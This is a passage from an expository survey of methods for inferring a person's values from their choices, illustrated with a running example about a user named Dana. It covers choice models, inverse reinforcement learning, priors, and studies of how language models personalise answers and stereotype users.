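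Take *u* as closeness minus hours of work, with *c* = 1.5 and *b* = 1. For the invitation at (2,5), *u* is 3, which is 1.5 above the appeal of staying in. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability is 1/1.22, or 0.82. The whole log looks like this:

| Invitation | Dana's answer | *u* | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | Accepted | 2 | 0.62 |
| (0,5) | Accepted | 5 | 0.97 |
| (1,4) | Accepted | 3 | 0.82 |
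| (2,5) | Accepted | 3 | 0.82 |
| (1,1) | Declined | 0 | 0.18 |
| (3,2) | Declined | −1 | 0.08 |
| (3,4) | Declined | 1 | 0.38 |
| (4,3) | Declined | −1 | 0.08 |
| (3,5) | Not yet answered | 2 | 0.62 |

The arithmetic is the same as in the single neural-network unit with equal weights, but in a choice model, the weights are a hypothesis about what Dana cares about. If that hypothesis is right, relieving her of an hour of work changes (3,5) to (2,5) and raises the chance that she sees her sister from 0.62 to 0.82.

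A program compares hypotheses by multiplying the probabilities each one gives to Dana's actual answers. The product is 0.18 for equal weights and 0.004 for a coin toss. It is 0.29 for the rule that counts work one and a half times, with a cut-off of 0.75 and the same *b*. That rule puts the chance of a "yes" to her sister at 0.44, so it predicts a refusal. The log is slightly better evidence for this rule than for equal weights, but a ratio of about 1.6 to 1 is very weak evidence.

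We also can't tell from the log how consistent Dana is, because both rules fit all eight answers, so raising *b* always improves the fit. At *b* = 2 the product for equal weights is already 0.46, and it approaches 1 as *b* grows without limit. Taken literally, the best fit implies that Dana never wavers, which is an implausible conclusion to draw from eight evenings. Programmers usually add a penalty for large weights.

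### Consistency or strength of feeling

Suppose *b* doubles to 2 while both weights and *c* halve. Now *u* is half the closeness minus half the work, and staying in has an appeal of 0.75. At (2,5), *u* is 1.5, and 2 × (1.5 − 0.75) is 1.5, as before. All nine probabilities stay the same, because 2 × (*u*/2 − *c*/2) equals *u* − *c* for every invitation, where *u* and *c* are the original values.

We therefore can't tell from a log of choices whether Dana cares a lot but answers erratically or cares less but answers consistently. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting *b* to 1. This convention doesn't affect the ratio between the weights, so one more hour of work cancels out one step of closeness whatever the value of *b*. An assistant can do a lot with such ratios if it only has to advise Dana, but it can't use them to decide whether an evening matters more to her or to her sister, because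 larger weights for one of them might only mean that person is more predictable.

The formula also leaves open why Dana's choices vary. Economists usually assume that she always picks what she likes best, but that an observer doesn't know everything that affects her choice. For example, she may have been ill on the night of (3,4). If these hidden influences have an extreme-value distribution, the logistic rule follows exactly. An early form of inverse reinforcement learning treated the variation as mistakes instead. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single evening, but they suggest different behaviour for an assistant. The assistant should pass on an unexpected refusal if it has a hidden reason, but check with Dana first if it may be a slip. Errors that are always in the same direction, such as overestimating every task, would distort the weights.

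### Choosing between several options

When someone chooses between two options, the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If option A has a reward of *r*A and option B has a reward of *r*B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

This is the same rule with *b* set to 1 and the appeal of staying in replaced by the reward of the other option. Developers of language models use it to learn from people who pick the better of two answers. For the driver who counted efficiency twice, the motorway's reward was only 0.2 higher than the city centre's, so under this rule the driver would take the motorway just 55% of the time.

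Since only the difference in reward matters, anything the two options share cancels out. Suppose a best friend (closeness 5) and a colleague (closeness 3) invite Dana out on the same night. The difference is 2, so she picks the friend with probability 0.88, however much work she has. The assistant could observe a thousand such choices and learn nothing about how much she minds neglecting her work, or whether she would rather have stayed in. To learn the weight on a feature, it needs choices between options that differ in that feature.

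With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its score. This rule can give misleading probabilities when options overlap. Suppose the sister's invitation is to a party, and her husband sends Dana a second invitation to the same party. If the program lists the two invitations as separate options, the chance that Dana goes rises from 0.62 to 0.77, although nothing about the party has changed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes a similar problem with routes that share some of their roads. Transport researchers have developed several corrections for it.

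### When one choice affects the next

So far we have treated each evening separately, but going out on Monday can leave Dana with more work on Tuesday. Suppose a friend at closeness 4 invites her out on Monday, when she has one hour of work due. If we consider Monday alone, the chance that she says yes is 0.82. But her sister has invited her out on Tuesday, and by staying in on Monday Dana could reduce Tuesday's work from three hours to one.

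To include this, the model first computes the value of Tuesday before Dana has decided how to spend it. This value is the logarithm of exp(1.5) + exp(*u*), which is slightly more than the better of the two scores. It is 4.08 with one hour of work and 2.47 with three. Going out on Monday has a total value of 3 + 2.47 = 5.47, and staying in has 1.5 + 4.08 = 5.58. The chance that Dana accepts on Monday falls to 0.47. An observer who looked only at Monday might take a refusal to mean that the friend matters little to her, when she was keeping Tuesday free for her sister.

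Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies this reasoning to long sequences of actions. Many patterns of behaviour would reproduce the averages in a log, such as the average amount of work on nights when Dana goes out. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random pattern that still matches those averages. It thus avoids reading more structure into the person's behaviour than the data require. The resulting probabilities follow the logistic rule, with long-run values in place of immediate rewards. The program finds the weights by repeating four steps:

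1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the probability of each action.
3. Work forwards to find how much of each consideration a person with these weights would accumulate on average.
4. Compare these amounts with the log and adjust the weights.

In step 4, the program compares the totals from Dana's separate evenings with the model's predictions. The four invitations she accepted add up to 16 steps of closeness and three hours of work, while the equal-weight model predicts 15.5 steps and 4.3 hours. Dana evidently avoids work more than the model predicts, so the program makes each hour of work count more heavily against going out.

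Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing. Google has since fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Tran and colleagues caution that a model can match observed paths without recovering preferences, because a flexible reward function can fit recording errors and the effects of missing options as if they were preferences. If a street was closed for a month and the data don't show it, the model may infer that drivers dislike the street, and its predictions will be good only until the street reopens.

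### Beliefs as well as preferences

Economists developed much the same mathematics in the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their models, a sequence of choices depends explicitly on the person's rewards, how much they discount the future, and what they believe their actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust show that the usual economic model and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are nearly equivalent. But economists have paid more attention to what happens when circumstances change, which is when beliefs matter most.

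Suppose Dana thinks that going out with three hours of work due might make her miss a deadline. If she puts the risk at 50% and the loss at 2 points, her expected loss is 1 point. A 10% risk of losing 10 points gives the same expected loss, so her log would look the same. Then her manager tells her that the risk is 10%. If she had thought it was 50%, her expected loss falls to 0.2 points and she should go out more often, but if she already thought it was 10%, nothing changes. An assistant that had learned only the expected loss couldn't predict how she would react.

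The usual solution is to make the strong assumption of rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the probabilities from data and attribute the rest of the behaviour to preferences. But if the real risk is 10% and Dana wrongly believes it is 50%, the researcher will infer that she would lose 10 points by missing a deadline instead of 2, and will mistake her anxiety for ambition. Some newer methods learn from observed sequences of events without estimating the probabilities, but, as Rawat and Rust point out, they still rely implicitly on rational expectations.

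Occasionally researchers can do the reverse and infer beliefs from behaviour, because they already know the reward. Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. The researchers used where the players aimed their serves to infer how likely the players thought each kind of serve was to succeed. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. Dana's evenings have no such obvious goal, so her assistant can't take her aims as given. It could at least ask her how firm she thinks the deadline is.

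### Learning what each value means in practice

Hours of work and closeness are considerations rather than values. To get from considerations to values, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn a scoring function for each value and then the weights one person gives those values, as in their example of the driver.

The method learns its scoring functions from comparisons, because watching someone act on a value shows only which option serves it best. If a driver who cares about sustainability always takes route A, we learn that A is better than B and C, but not which of B and C is worse. Each comparison consists of two action sequences and a number for how much better one serves a given value than the other. A neural network learns to reproduce these numbers through the Bradley–Terry formula. In practice, people could rate each sequence on a scale, and the program could convert the ratings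 into these numbers. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then finds the person's weights on the values from their behaviour. The weights can't be negative, so the model can't represent someone who wants to work against a value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose weights they had set. In one simulation, firefighters balance "professionalism" (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving lives at any cost). The method recovered their weights almost perfectly. For example, it estimated weights of 0.401 and 0.601 for a firefighter whose true weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

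In the other simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their routes exactly, but often got their weights wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Correct predictions on other pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
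| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability at all, yet the method gives sustainability a weight of 0.15. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and one who wants to save fuel often take the same route. The error does little harm as long as that remains true. If the driver bought an electric car, or the city lowered its speed limits, the fastest and most sustainable routes could differ, and the wrong weights would start to matter. Dana's log would have the same problem if her closest friends invited her only on quiet evenings.

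These simulations show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, since the simulated people did choose by adding up weighted scores. When learning the weights, the algorithm also had each simulated person's complete rule of behaviour instead of a sample of their actions. For Dana, that would mean knowing the exact probability of every answer she might give. Simulations can't show whether real people share one understanding of each value, or whether their values guide their choices as directly as the model assumes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results extend to real data. They have tested a similar method on real data for one-off decisions, but not yet for sequences of decisions.

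### Users who weigh the same values differently

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many users at once. It keeps the assumption that people share an understanding of each value, and also assumes that people with similar weights form groups. The algorithm learns a set of scoring functions shared by everyone, a set of weights for each group, and a way of acting that suits each group.

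The algorithm alternates between assigning each user to the group whose weights best predict that user's choices and adjusting the weights and scoring functions to fit. Meanwhile, it tries out behaviour based on its current estimates, and users compare the results. These comparisons therefore cover the kind of behaviour it is likely to produce, which a fixed set of comparisons may hardly include.

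The researchers again used simulated people, 15 firefighters and 28 users of a self-driving car that balances speed of arrival, safety and comfort. They measured how often a group's weights correctly predicted its members' preferences:

| Method | Firefighters | Car users |
|---|---|---|
| Groups learned from a fixed set of comparisons | 92% | 77% |
| Earlier interactive method | 92% | 89% |
| New interactive method | 97% | 91% |

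In the car simulation, the new method used four to six groups to describe 14 different sets of weights, with only a small loss of accuracy, though the users' own comparisons matched the learned meaning of comfort only about 75% of the time. The fixed comparisons led to incompetent behaviour in both simulations, which gives some support for asking users questions instead of relying on a log alone.

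For an assistant with one user, the groups are mainly a starting point. The initial data included 100 comparisons per simulated user for overall preferences and 100 more for each value, far more than Dana is likely to answer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that some groups with different weights behaved identically, so behaviour alone would not reveal which of those groups someone belonged to.

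### Personal mixtures of shared rewards

Other researchers avoid naming the values in advance. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe a method called PReF that represents each user's reward function as a mixture of components shared by everyone:

reward for a user = weight 1 × component 1 + weight 2 × component 2 + …

Suppose one component measures how brief an answer is and the other how warm it is, and Dana's weights are 0.2 and 0.7. An answer that scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth is worth 0.4 to her. One that scores 0 for brevity and 2 for warmth is worth 1.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks the warm answer 73% of the time.

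PReF learns the components from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, where each filled cell records which answer the user preferred. It searches for a few patterns that explain most of the table, much as a film recommender might find that a taste for horror explains many people's ratings. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and learns only the weights, choosing each question to reduce uncertainty about them as much as possible.

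With so few numbers left to learn, a short questionnaire can be enough. In tests with simulated users, played by a language model, PReF needed five answers from a new user to outperform a standard reward model that ignores individual differences. Shenfeld and colleagues say that estimating a real user's weights takes 10 to 20 answers, and in their human evaluation the personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. In Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize*, Aldo Pacchiano, one of PReF's creators, suggests using it for customer-support bots that a person may contact only once. Ten comparisons seem a lot to ask of a one-time customer, but they would be reasonable for an assistant that Dana uses every day.

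The weights are hard to interpret as values, though, because the components aren't unique. If we replaced brevity and warmth with their sum and difference, Dana's weights would become 0.45 and −0.25, and every prediction would stay the same. The model also uses a weighted sum of the components, so if Dana likes some warmth, it implies that she always likes more. A related approach gives each user an ideal point and predicts that they will prefer answers closer to it, which suits someone who wants a little humour but not a lot.

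A more serious doubt is whether personal weights help with real people. Answers tuned to one user's weights might beat the default answers only because they suit tastes that most users share. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by splitting each user's weights into a shared part and a personal adjustment. It applies this method to PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of real people's choices between AI answers.

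For 200 users in the Community Alignment dataset, who had each typically made about 225 comparisons, an off-the-shelf reward model picked the preferred answer 64% of the time. The shared weights raised this to 67%, and adding the personal adjustments changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, an adjustment based on five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and one based on 50 was no better than the shared weights alone. Personal adjustments gave no reliable benefit on the PRISM dataset either.

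The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. With 60 invented users who often disagreed about the same pair of answers, personal weights reached 91% accuracy and shared weights only 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They note that the method could still have missed weaker preferences or preferences of a different form. They also reran LoRe, an earlier method whose published results had been too high because of a software bug. It fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised people's choices.

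These findings don't necessarily contradict the results for PReF, which chooses informative questions instead of learning from existing comparisons. Much of the difference may also come from how consistently users answer. Suppose an assistant infers which of two styles a user prefers from the majority of five answers. If the user picks the preferred style 90% of the time, as a language model playing a clear role might, the majority is right 99% of the time. If the user picks it only 60% of the time, the majority is right just 68% of the time. A small number of comparisons that is enough for simulated users can therefore be far too small for people.

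Comparisons may not be the best source of information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a method that needs no labelled comparisons from the user matched the strongest personal reward model on three datasets. However, the paper measured overlap in wording with a reference text, and such overlap has little to do with a person's values.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a range of plausible weights for each user. Earlier methods give a single best estimate, however few questions the user has answered. After five comparisons, Dana's weight on warmth might lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.3, and her assistant could stay close to the shared weights until her answers gave it good reason to depart from them.

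## Priors: what the system assumes before it has seen much of the user

Suppose Dana's assistant sees her decline three invitations from relatives, all on nights when she has a lot of work due. Perhaps she cares more about work than about family. Perhaps family comes first for her, but her employer won't tolerate a missed deadline. Or perhaps family comes first, she is free to choose, and she happened to have three bad evenings. How much the assistant should believe each explanation depends partly on its prior, which is how likely it thought each explanation was before it saw her decline.

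Bayes' rule turns priors into updated probabilities, called posteriors. For each hypothesis, the assistant multiplies the prior by the probability that Dana would decline three times if the hypothesis were true. It then divides by the total, 0.2695, so that the posteriors add up to 100%:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of declining on a busy night | Prior × chance of three refusals | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
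| Family first, free to choose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.0135 | 5% |
| Family first, under pressure from her employer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024 | 38% |
| Work first | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.8³ = 0.1536 | 57% |

The assistant began by thinking it most likely that Dana was free to choose, and three refusals almost ruled that out. A mistake in this prior does little lasting harm. Even if the assistant had started out 90% sure that she was free and put family first, ten refusals would have brought that down to about 0.05%. Statisticians say that the data wash out the prior. (The calculation treats the evenings as independent, so three refusals in one hectic week should count for less.)

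The "pressure" and "work first" hypotheses began at odds of 2 to 3. Both assign the same probability to any given answer on a busy night, so after ten refusals they stand at 40% and 60%, and more refusals or acceptances on busy nights would not change that. If the two priors had been swapped, the same record would have left the assistant thinking that Dana probably puts family first. An assistant that believes she is under pressure might help her ask for more time, while one that believes she puts work first might start turning down her relatives for her.

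Only a different kind of evidence can shift these odds. Say Dana's manager is away one evening and nobody will check whether she meets the deadline. If pressure was the reason for her refusals, she should now decline only 30% of the time, but if she puts work first, she should still decline 80% of the time. If she accepts, the probability that she puts family first rises from 43% to 73%. Without such evidence, the assistant's view of Dana's values depends on where it got the 0.2 and the 0.3. No evidence at all can raise the probability of a hypothesis that nobody thought of, because its prior is in effect zero and multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

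### Simplicity

One proposal is to give simpler hypotheses higher priors. Sezener's framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour does this by drawing on Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. In this theory, every hypothesis is a computer program that could have produced the observations. Its prior halves with each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable.

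This prior gives some probability to every pattern that a computer could generate, and it requires no data about other people. It also helps protect the assistant from silly conclusions. "Dana likes going out except when she has exactly three hours of work due" may fit a short log, but the exception takes extra bits to write down, so this hypothesis starts with a lower probability than "Dana likes going out."

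Nobody can compute the prior exactly, which is the drawback people mention most. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which Sezener cites, deals with this by also penalising programs that take a long time to run. A harder problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains, changing the language changes the length of the shortest program, and therefore the number of wrong predictions, only by a constant. That is reassuring if the aim is to predict Dana's answers, at least in the long run.

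A preference for simplicity tends to favour the assumption that people want whatever they do. To describe Dana as putting family first but being under pressure, a program needs both a value and something that works against it, so in most languages it will be longer than a program that describes her as putting work first. If the pressure takes ten extra bits, the odds of the first description against the second become roughly 1 to 1,000 instead of 2 to 3, and no number of ordinary refusals will correct them. There is also a proof that simplicity alone can't be relied on to pick out the right values.

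### Biology and stories

A system could also start from what people are known to have in common. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part includes attachment, playfulness, anxiety and anger, which neuroscientists have studied in many species. Sarma and Hay suggest giving a value-learning system this part at the outset. The system would then work out the rest from human behaviour and culture.

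Sarma and Hay argue that a system with a better starting point needs fewer examples, and so has fewer chances to do harm while it learns. They imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet would be nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves it. A robot that expected such attachment would be less likely to cook the pet. Biology still leaves much open, since, as they point out, a farmer may be fond of some animals, eat others, and do both with a few. They propose this as a direction for research and don't test it.

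Stories contain more of the cultural part. They can also teach what people avoid doing, which is hard to demonstrate by example. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name labels the behaviour in each sentence as good or bad. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns and trained classifiers on half of the sentences. The best classifier, built on the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4% for BERT without this training. Twenty people matched the comic 82% of the time on the same task, which suggests that the classifier had learned the cartoonists' particular idea of good behaviour.

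Frazier and colleagues tested whether the prior carried over to other material by applying it to plot outlines from a 1928 handbook for writers and to summaries of science fiction. Five people labelled each event as normal or not, and the researchers discarded events on which the labellers disagreed too much, which removed 38% of the outlines and 44% of the summaries. Norms for the discarded events vary from person to person, so an assistant with one user would most need help with those events. The researchers say that the comic represents Western, and specifically American, values.

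Both kinds of prior would make some hypotheses about Dana very improbable, such as that she feels nothing for her sister or would happily steal from her. But every row of the table is consistent with Dana being a mammal with a job, and ordinary norms approve both of finishing one's work and of turning up for one's family. Neither source gives much reason to prefer a ratio of 2 to 3 over one of 3 to 2.

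### Other users

Developers with many users can estimate a prior from those users' records. The standard tool is a hierarchical model. Its upper level describes how people in a population differ, and its lower level describes one person, whom the model treats as a draw from that population.

For example, other users might accept 60% of their relatives' invitations on busy nights. Suppose they vary enough that this average deserves as much weight as ten of Dana's own answers. After she has declined three times, the model puts her chance of accepting at

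(0.6 × 10 + 0) / (10 + 3) = 46%.

If Dana accepts 20 of 100 invitations, the estimate is (6 + 20) / 110, or 24%, which is close to her own rate of 20%. The model also learns the weight of ten from the data. If users were nearly all alike, the average might count as much as a hundred of Dana's answers, and if they differed widely, it might count only as much as one or two.

The fuller results of Jiang and colleagues' World Values Survey experiment show how useful other people can be. For each of 800 people, the researchers hid 39 answers and rewrote the others as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". In the coarser version of the task, a prediction only had to be on the right side of the question:

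| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The answer of the most similar respondent | 69.8% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

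The last two methods count how many statements two people share, without using any theory of values. The better one comes within about a point of the model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task, but it needs a large pool of people to search. Its accuracy fell to 70.4% with 1,600 respondents instead of about 92,000.

De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistics of this kind work well for some tasks, such as recommending a band a Spotify listener has never heard. He doubts that they can cover everything people care about, because many situations are too personal to have close precedents and some outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have none.

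If the other users' records also contain only answers to invitations, they are ambiguous in the same way as Dana's, and pooling them will not show how many of the people who decline are under pressure. A developer would have to ask those people. If 80 out of 200 blamed their employer and 120 said that work came first, that would give some support to odds of 2 to 3 that someone who declines is under pressure, although a few of the 80 might be making excuses.

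### What a language model already assumes

A language model has a prior whether or not anyone chose it. In the table above, GPT-4o beat random choice by nine points with no information about the person, because its prior partly matched what people generally think. But always choosing the most common answer scored another ten points higher, so the prior was not very accurate. On the finer version of the task, which also required the right strength of opinion, GPT-4o did worse with 200 of the person's own statements (35.6%) than with demographic facts alone (40.7%), and both scores were below the 48.7% from always choosing the most common answer.

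Such a prior is broad enough to provide sensible guesses about employers, sisters and deadlines without a survey on any of them, and the model could suggest explanations for Dana's refusals that a programmer had left out. However, nobody can look up its numbers. A developer can see the 0.2 and 0.3 in a table and argue about them, but a language model's equivalents are spread over billions of weights and may change with the wording of the question. Yun and colleagues found that a model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, which gives some idea of the direction of the bias.

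### Inferring one value from another

All of these priors describe people in general. Once the system has learned some of a person's values, it may be able to use them to infer others, including those that never show in behaviour, such as de Font-Reaulx's objection to scorpions in his bedroom. He argues that a small sample of values can be enough to predict others, because people predict each other's values all the time, even those of strangers. Many researchers think human values are too messy for this.

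His explanation is that people value many things as means to something else. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every outcome *x* that *o* affects,

where r(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is the expected value, as far as *x* is concerned, if *o* happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Say Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The expected values are −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her even if she gets nothing else out of it. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

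A system with a record of what Miriam thinks of flu and vaccines can therefore predict, before she has ever been vaccinated, that she will want to be. It can also reason in the other direction, from the vaccination to her wish to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't do this. From her vaccination, it would infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, with no link to flu. He proposes storing values in a network of causes and effects instead. If Dana's sister moved to another city, an assistant with such a network could infer that Dana would welcome a cheap train ticket there, even though nothing in her log mentions trains.

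Reasoning from ends to means is the stronger half of the argument, provided that the system knows what the person believes. Reasoning from means to ends has the same problem as Dana's refusals, since Miriam may have been vaccinated only because her employer required it. The most convincing examples also involve values that nearly everyone shares. Anyone can infer that a stranger would dislike scorpions or a global catastrophe. Such inferences matter a great deal for the safety of powerful systems, but they don't help distinguish one user from another. The structure also doesn't connect basic values to each other. Dana's caring about her sister isn't a means to doing well at work, so knowing how much she cares about one doesn't imply how much she cares about the other. Schwartz's circle does predict a link between such values, but only as a tendency across many people.

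*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test than Jiang and colleagues' by hiding a whole area of a person's values. It used World Values Survey answers from 480 people in 12 countries. Language models told to act as sociologists summarised each person's answers in 13 areas, such as religion, migration and economics. Another model used the summaries to answer the survey as that person. With all 13 summaries, its answers were in the right range 90.8% of the time, which mostly shows that the summaries were faithful. When the researchers removed the summary for one area and asked about that area, accuracy averaged 57.4%. It was 52.1% when the model had a plain list of the person's other statements instead.

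Accuracy was 71% for security and 68% for religion, but only 46% for economic values. Predictions tended to be worse in areas where people's answers varied more (a correlation of −0.58), so some of the success probably came from knowing what most people think. A comparison with the most common answer in each country would show how much. The results give de Font-Reaulx modest support at best, but the survey summaries contained few of the beliefs about causes that he claims link a person's values.

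Selecting the relevant evidence seems to improve predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a program that first identified what the answer to a question might depend on, then searched the respondent's other answers for evidence on those points. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, predicted about 57% of answers exactly from the full survey transcript and 62% from the selected evidence. In a second wave of the survey, the figures were 56% and 63%.

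### Group averages and atypical people

When an assistant knows little about a user, the easiest way to guess the user's values is from facts such as age, education and occupation. These guesses can be accurate on average and still be wrong every time for the same atypical people.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured how far demographic facts push a model's answers towards those typical of a person's demographic group. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and had seven language models answer 55 questions for each, with and without a short demographic profile. The profile made five of the models more accurate. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with the person's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But in 80.8% of cases its answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. The answers of another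 randomly chosen member of the group were closer than the person's own in about 50% of cases.

The gap between 80.8% and 50% is less bad than it looks, because a sensible hierarchical model would also score high on this measure while it knew little about the person. Similarly, the best guess of a stranger's height is the average, and nearly everyone is further from the average than that guess. Caution is a weaker explanation for two other results. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, became less accurate with the profile and still moved towards the group in 69% of cases. In five of the seven models, the typical answers of different groups were further apart than they are among real people.

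*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports similar exaggeration. Among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' simulated answers they explained 60 to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Some of this is expected if a model has only a few facts about each simulated person, because it has little else to base differences on. Even so, an assistant that relied on such answers to understand its user would be far too confident in inferring the user's view of banks from their politics.

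People at the extremes probably lose the most. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4, read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire for them. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or low scores, the models' answers often stayed close to the centre, or were accurate at one end of the scale and inaccurate at the other. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and more text didn't reliably reduce the errors. The study measured personality traits rather than values, but an assistant could easily make the same mistake with someone who cares unusually little about achievement.

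A label can affect advice as well as predictions. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), which examines advice for autistic users, reports that in its test scenarios language models were more likely to recommend skipping a social event to users described as introverted. An assistant that had labelled Dana an introvert might tell her to stay at home because of that label, even if she had loved every dinner with her sister.

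Zhong and colleagues suggest learning about users from their conversations instead of from a profile. When they replaced the profile with a conversation, the average share of cases in which the model moved towards the group fell from 66% to 44%, and for GPT-5.1 it fell to 32%. However, moving away from the group helps only if the answers also move towards the person, and GPT-5.1 and three other models gave less accurate answers than they had with no information about the user. This is probably because another model had written the conversations from the same demographic facts, so they contained nothing about the individual's values. With 80 real conversations, three out of four models again moved away from the group average, but that test measured only distance from the group, not accuracy.

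*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person's own earlier judgements help predict which values that person will see in a text. Five computer science students read 50 short texts in which Dutch residents explained their views on energy policy, and labelled the sentiment, emotions, argument, topic and values in each. The students' value labels agreed hardly more than chance would produce, so the majority label would have been a poor prediction for any of them. A small language model then predicted each student's value labels. With no information about the student, its average F1 score, which is 1 when a program finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones, was 0.22. The score rose to 0.35 when the input included the student's other labels for that text and for nine similar ones. Adding only one kind of label, such as emotions, did not clearly improve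 the score.

This evidence is encouraging but slight, because it comes from only five people and seeing security in somebody else's argument is different from valuing it. The experiment also didn't test demographic data. Dobrinoiu and colleagues rely instead on earlier research, in which adding such data did not significantly improve predictions of people's labels. In Wang and colleagues' results, removing demographic facts lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when the relevant area of values was hidden, but by only 0.2 when the profile covered it. This suggests that demographic facts are most useful where direct evidence is missing, as Bayes' rule would lead one to expect of a prior.

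Language models fill gaps with baseless claims more often than with stereotypes. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), Sun, Zhang and Sheng gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model, which agreed with a human checker on 95% of a sample, judged whether the three facts supported each claim about the user. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went too far. On average, 10.5% of claims relied on a stereotype and 31.1% had no basis. The rate of unsupported claims was 27% for the gift and 59% for the apartment. The apartment rate is high partly because nobody can describe an unseen apartment without making things up.

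Inventions do more damage if the assistant saves them. In a small pilot with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues found that the five models that accumulated inferences fastest deleted no more than 5% of their earlier ones, though the instructions had told them to preserve what they had stored. Dana's assistant could make the same mistake with a reasonable inference. After three refusals, it might write "puts work first" in its notes because it gives that hypothesis a 57% probability. If it later treats the note as fact, it cuts the probability that she puts family first from 43% to zero, where it will stay even if she accepts every invitation her sister sends.

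## Why one record fits opposite values

Dana's assistant can be wrong about her for many ordinary reasons. Its log is short, it has no information on whether she was ill on the night of (3,4), and its prior may suit other people better than her. P4, the premise that a system can work out values from fully described actions, could still be true. To test P4 without these problems, suppose the assistant has a record of what Dana would do in every situation she could face and what would happen as a result. It could then predict her behaviour perfectly, but it might still be unable to tell whether she loves or hates her sister.

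### Three kinds of ambiguity

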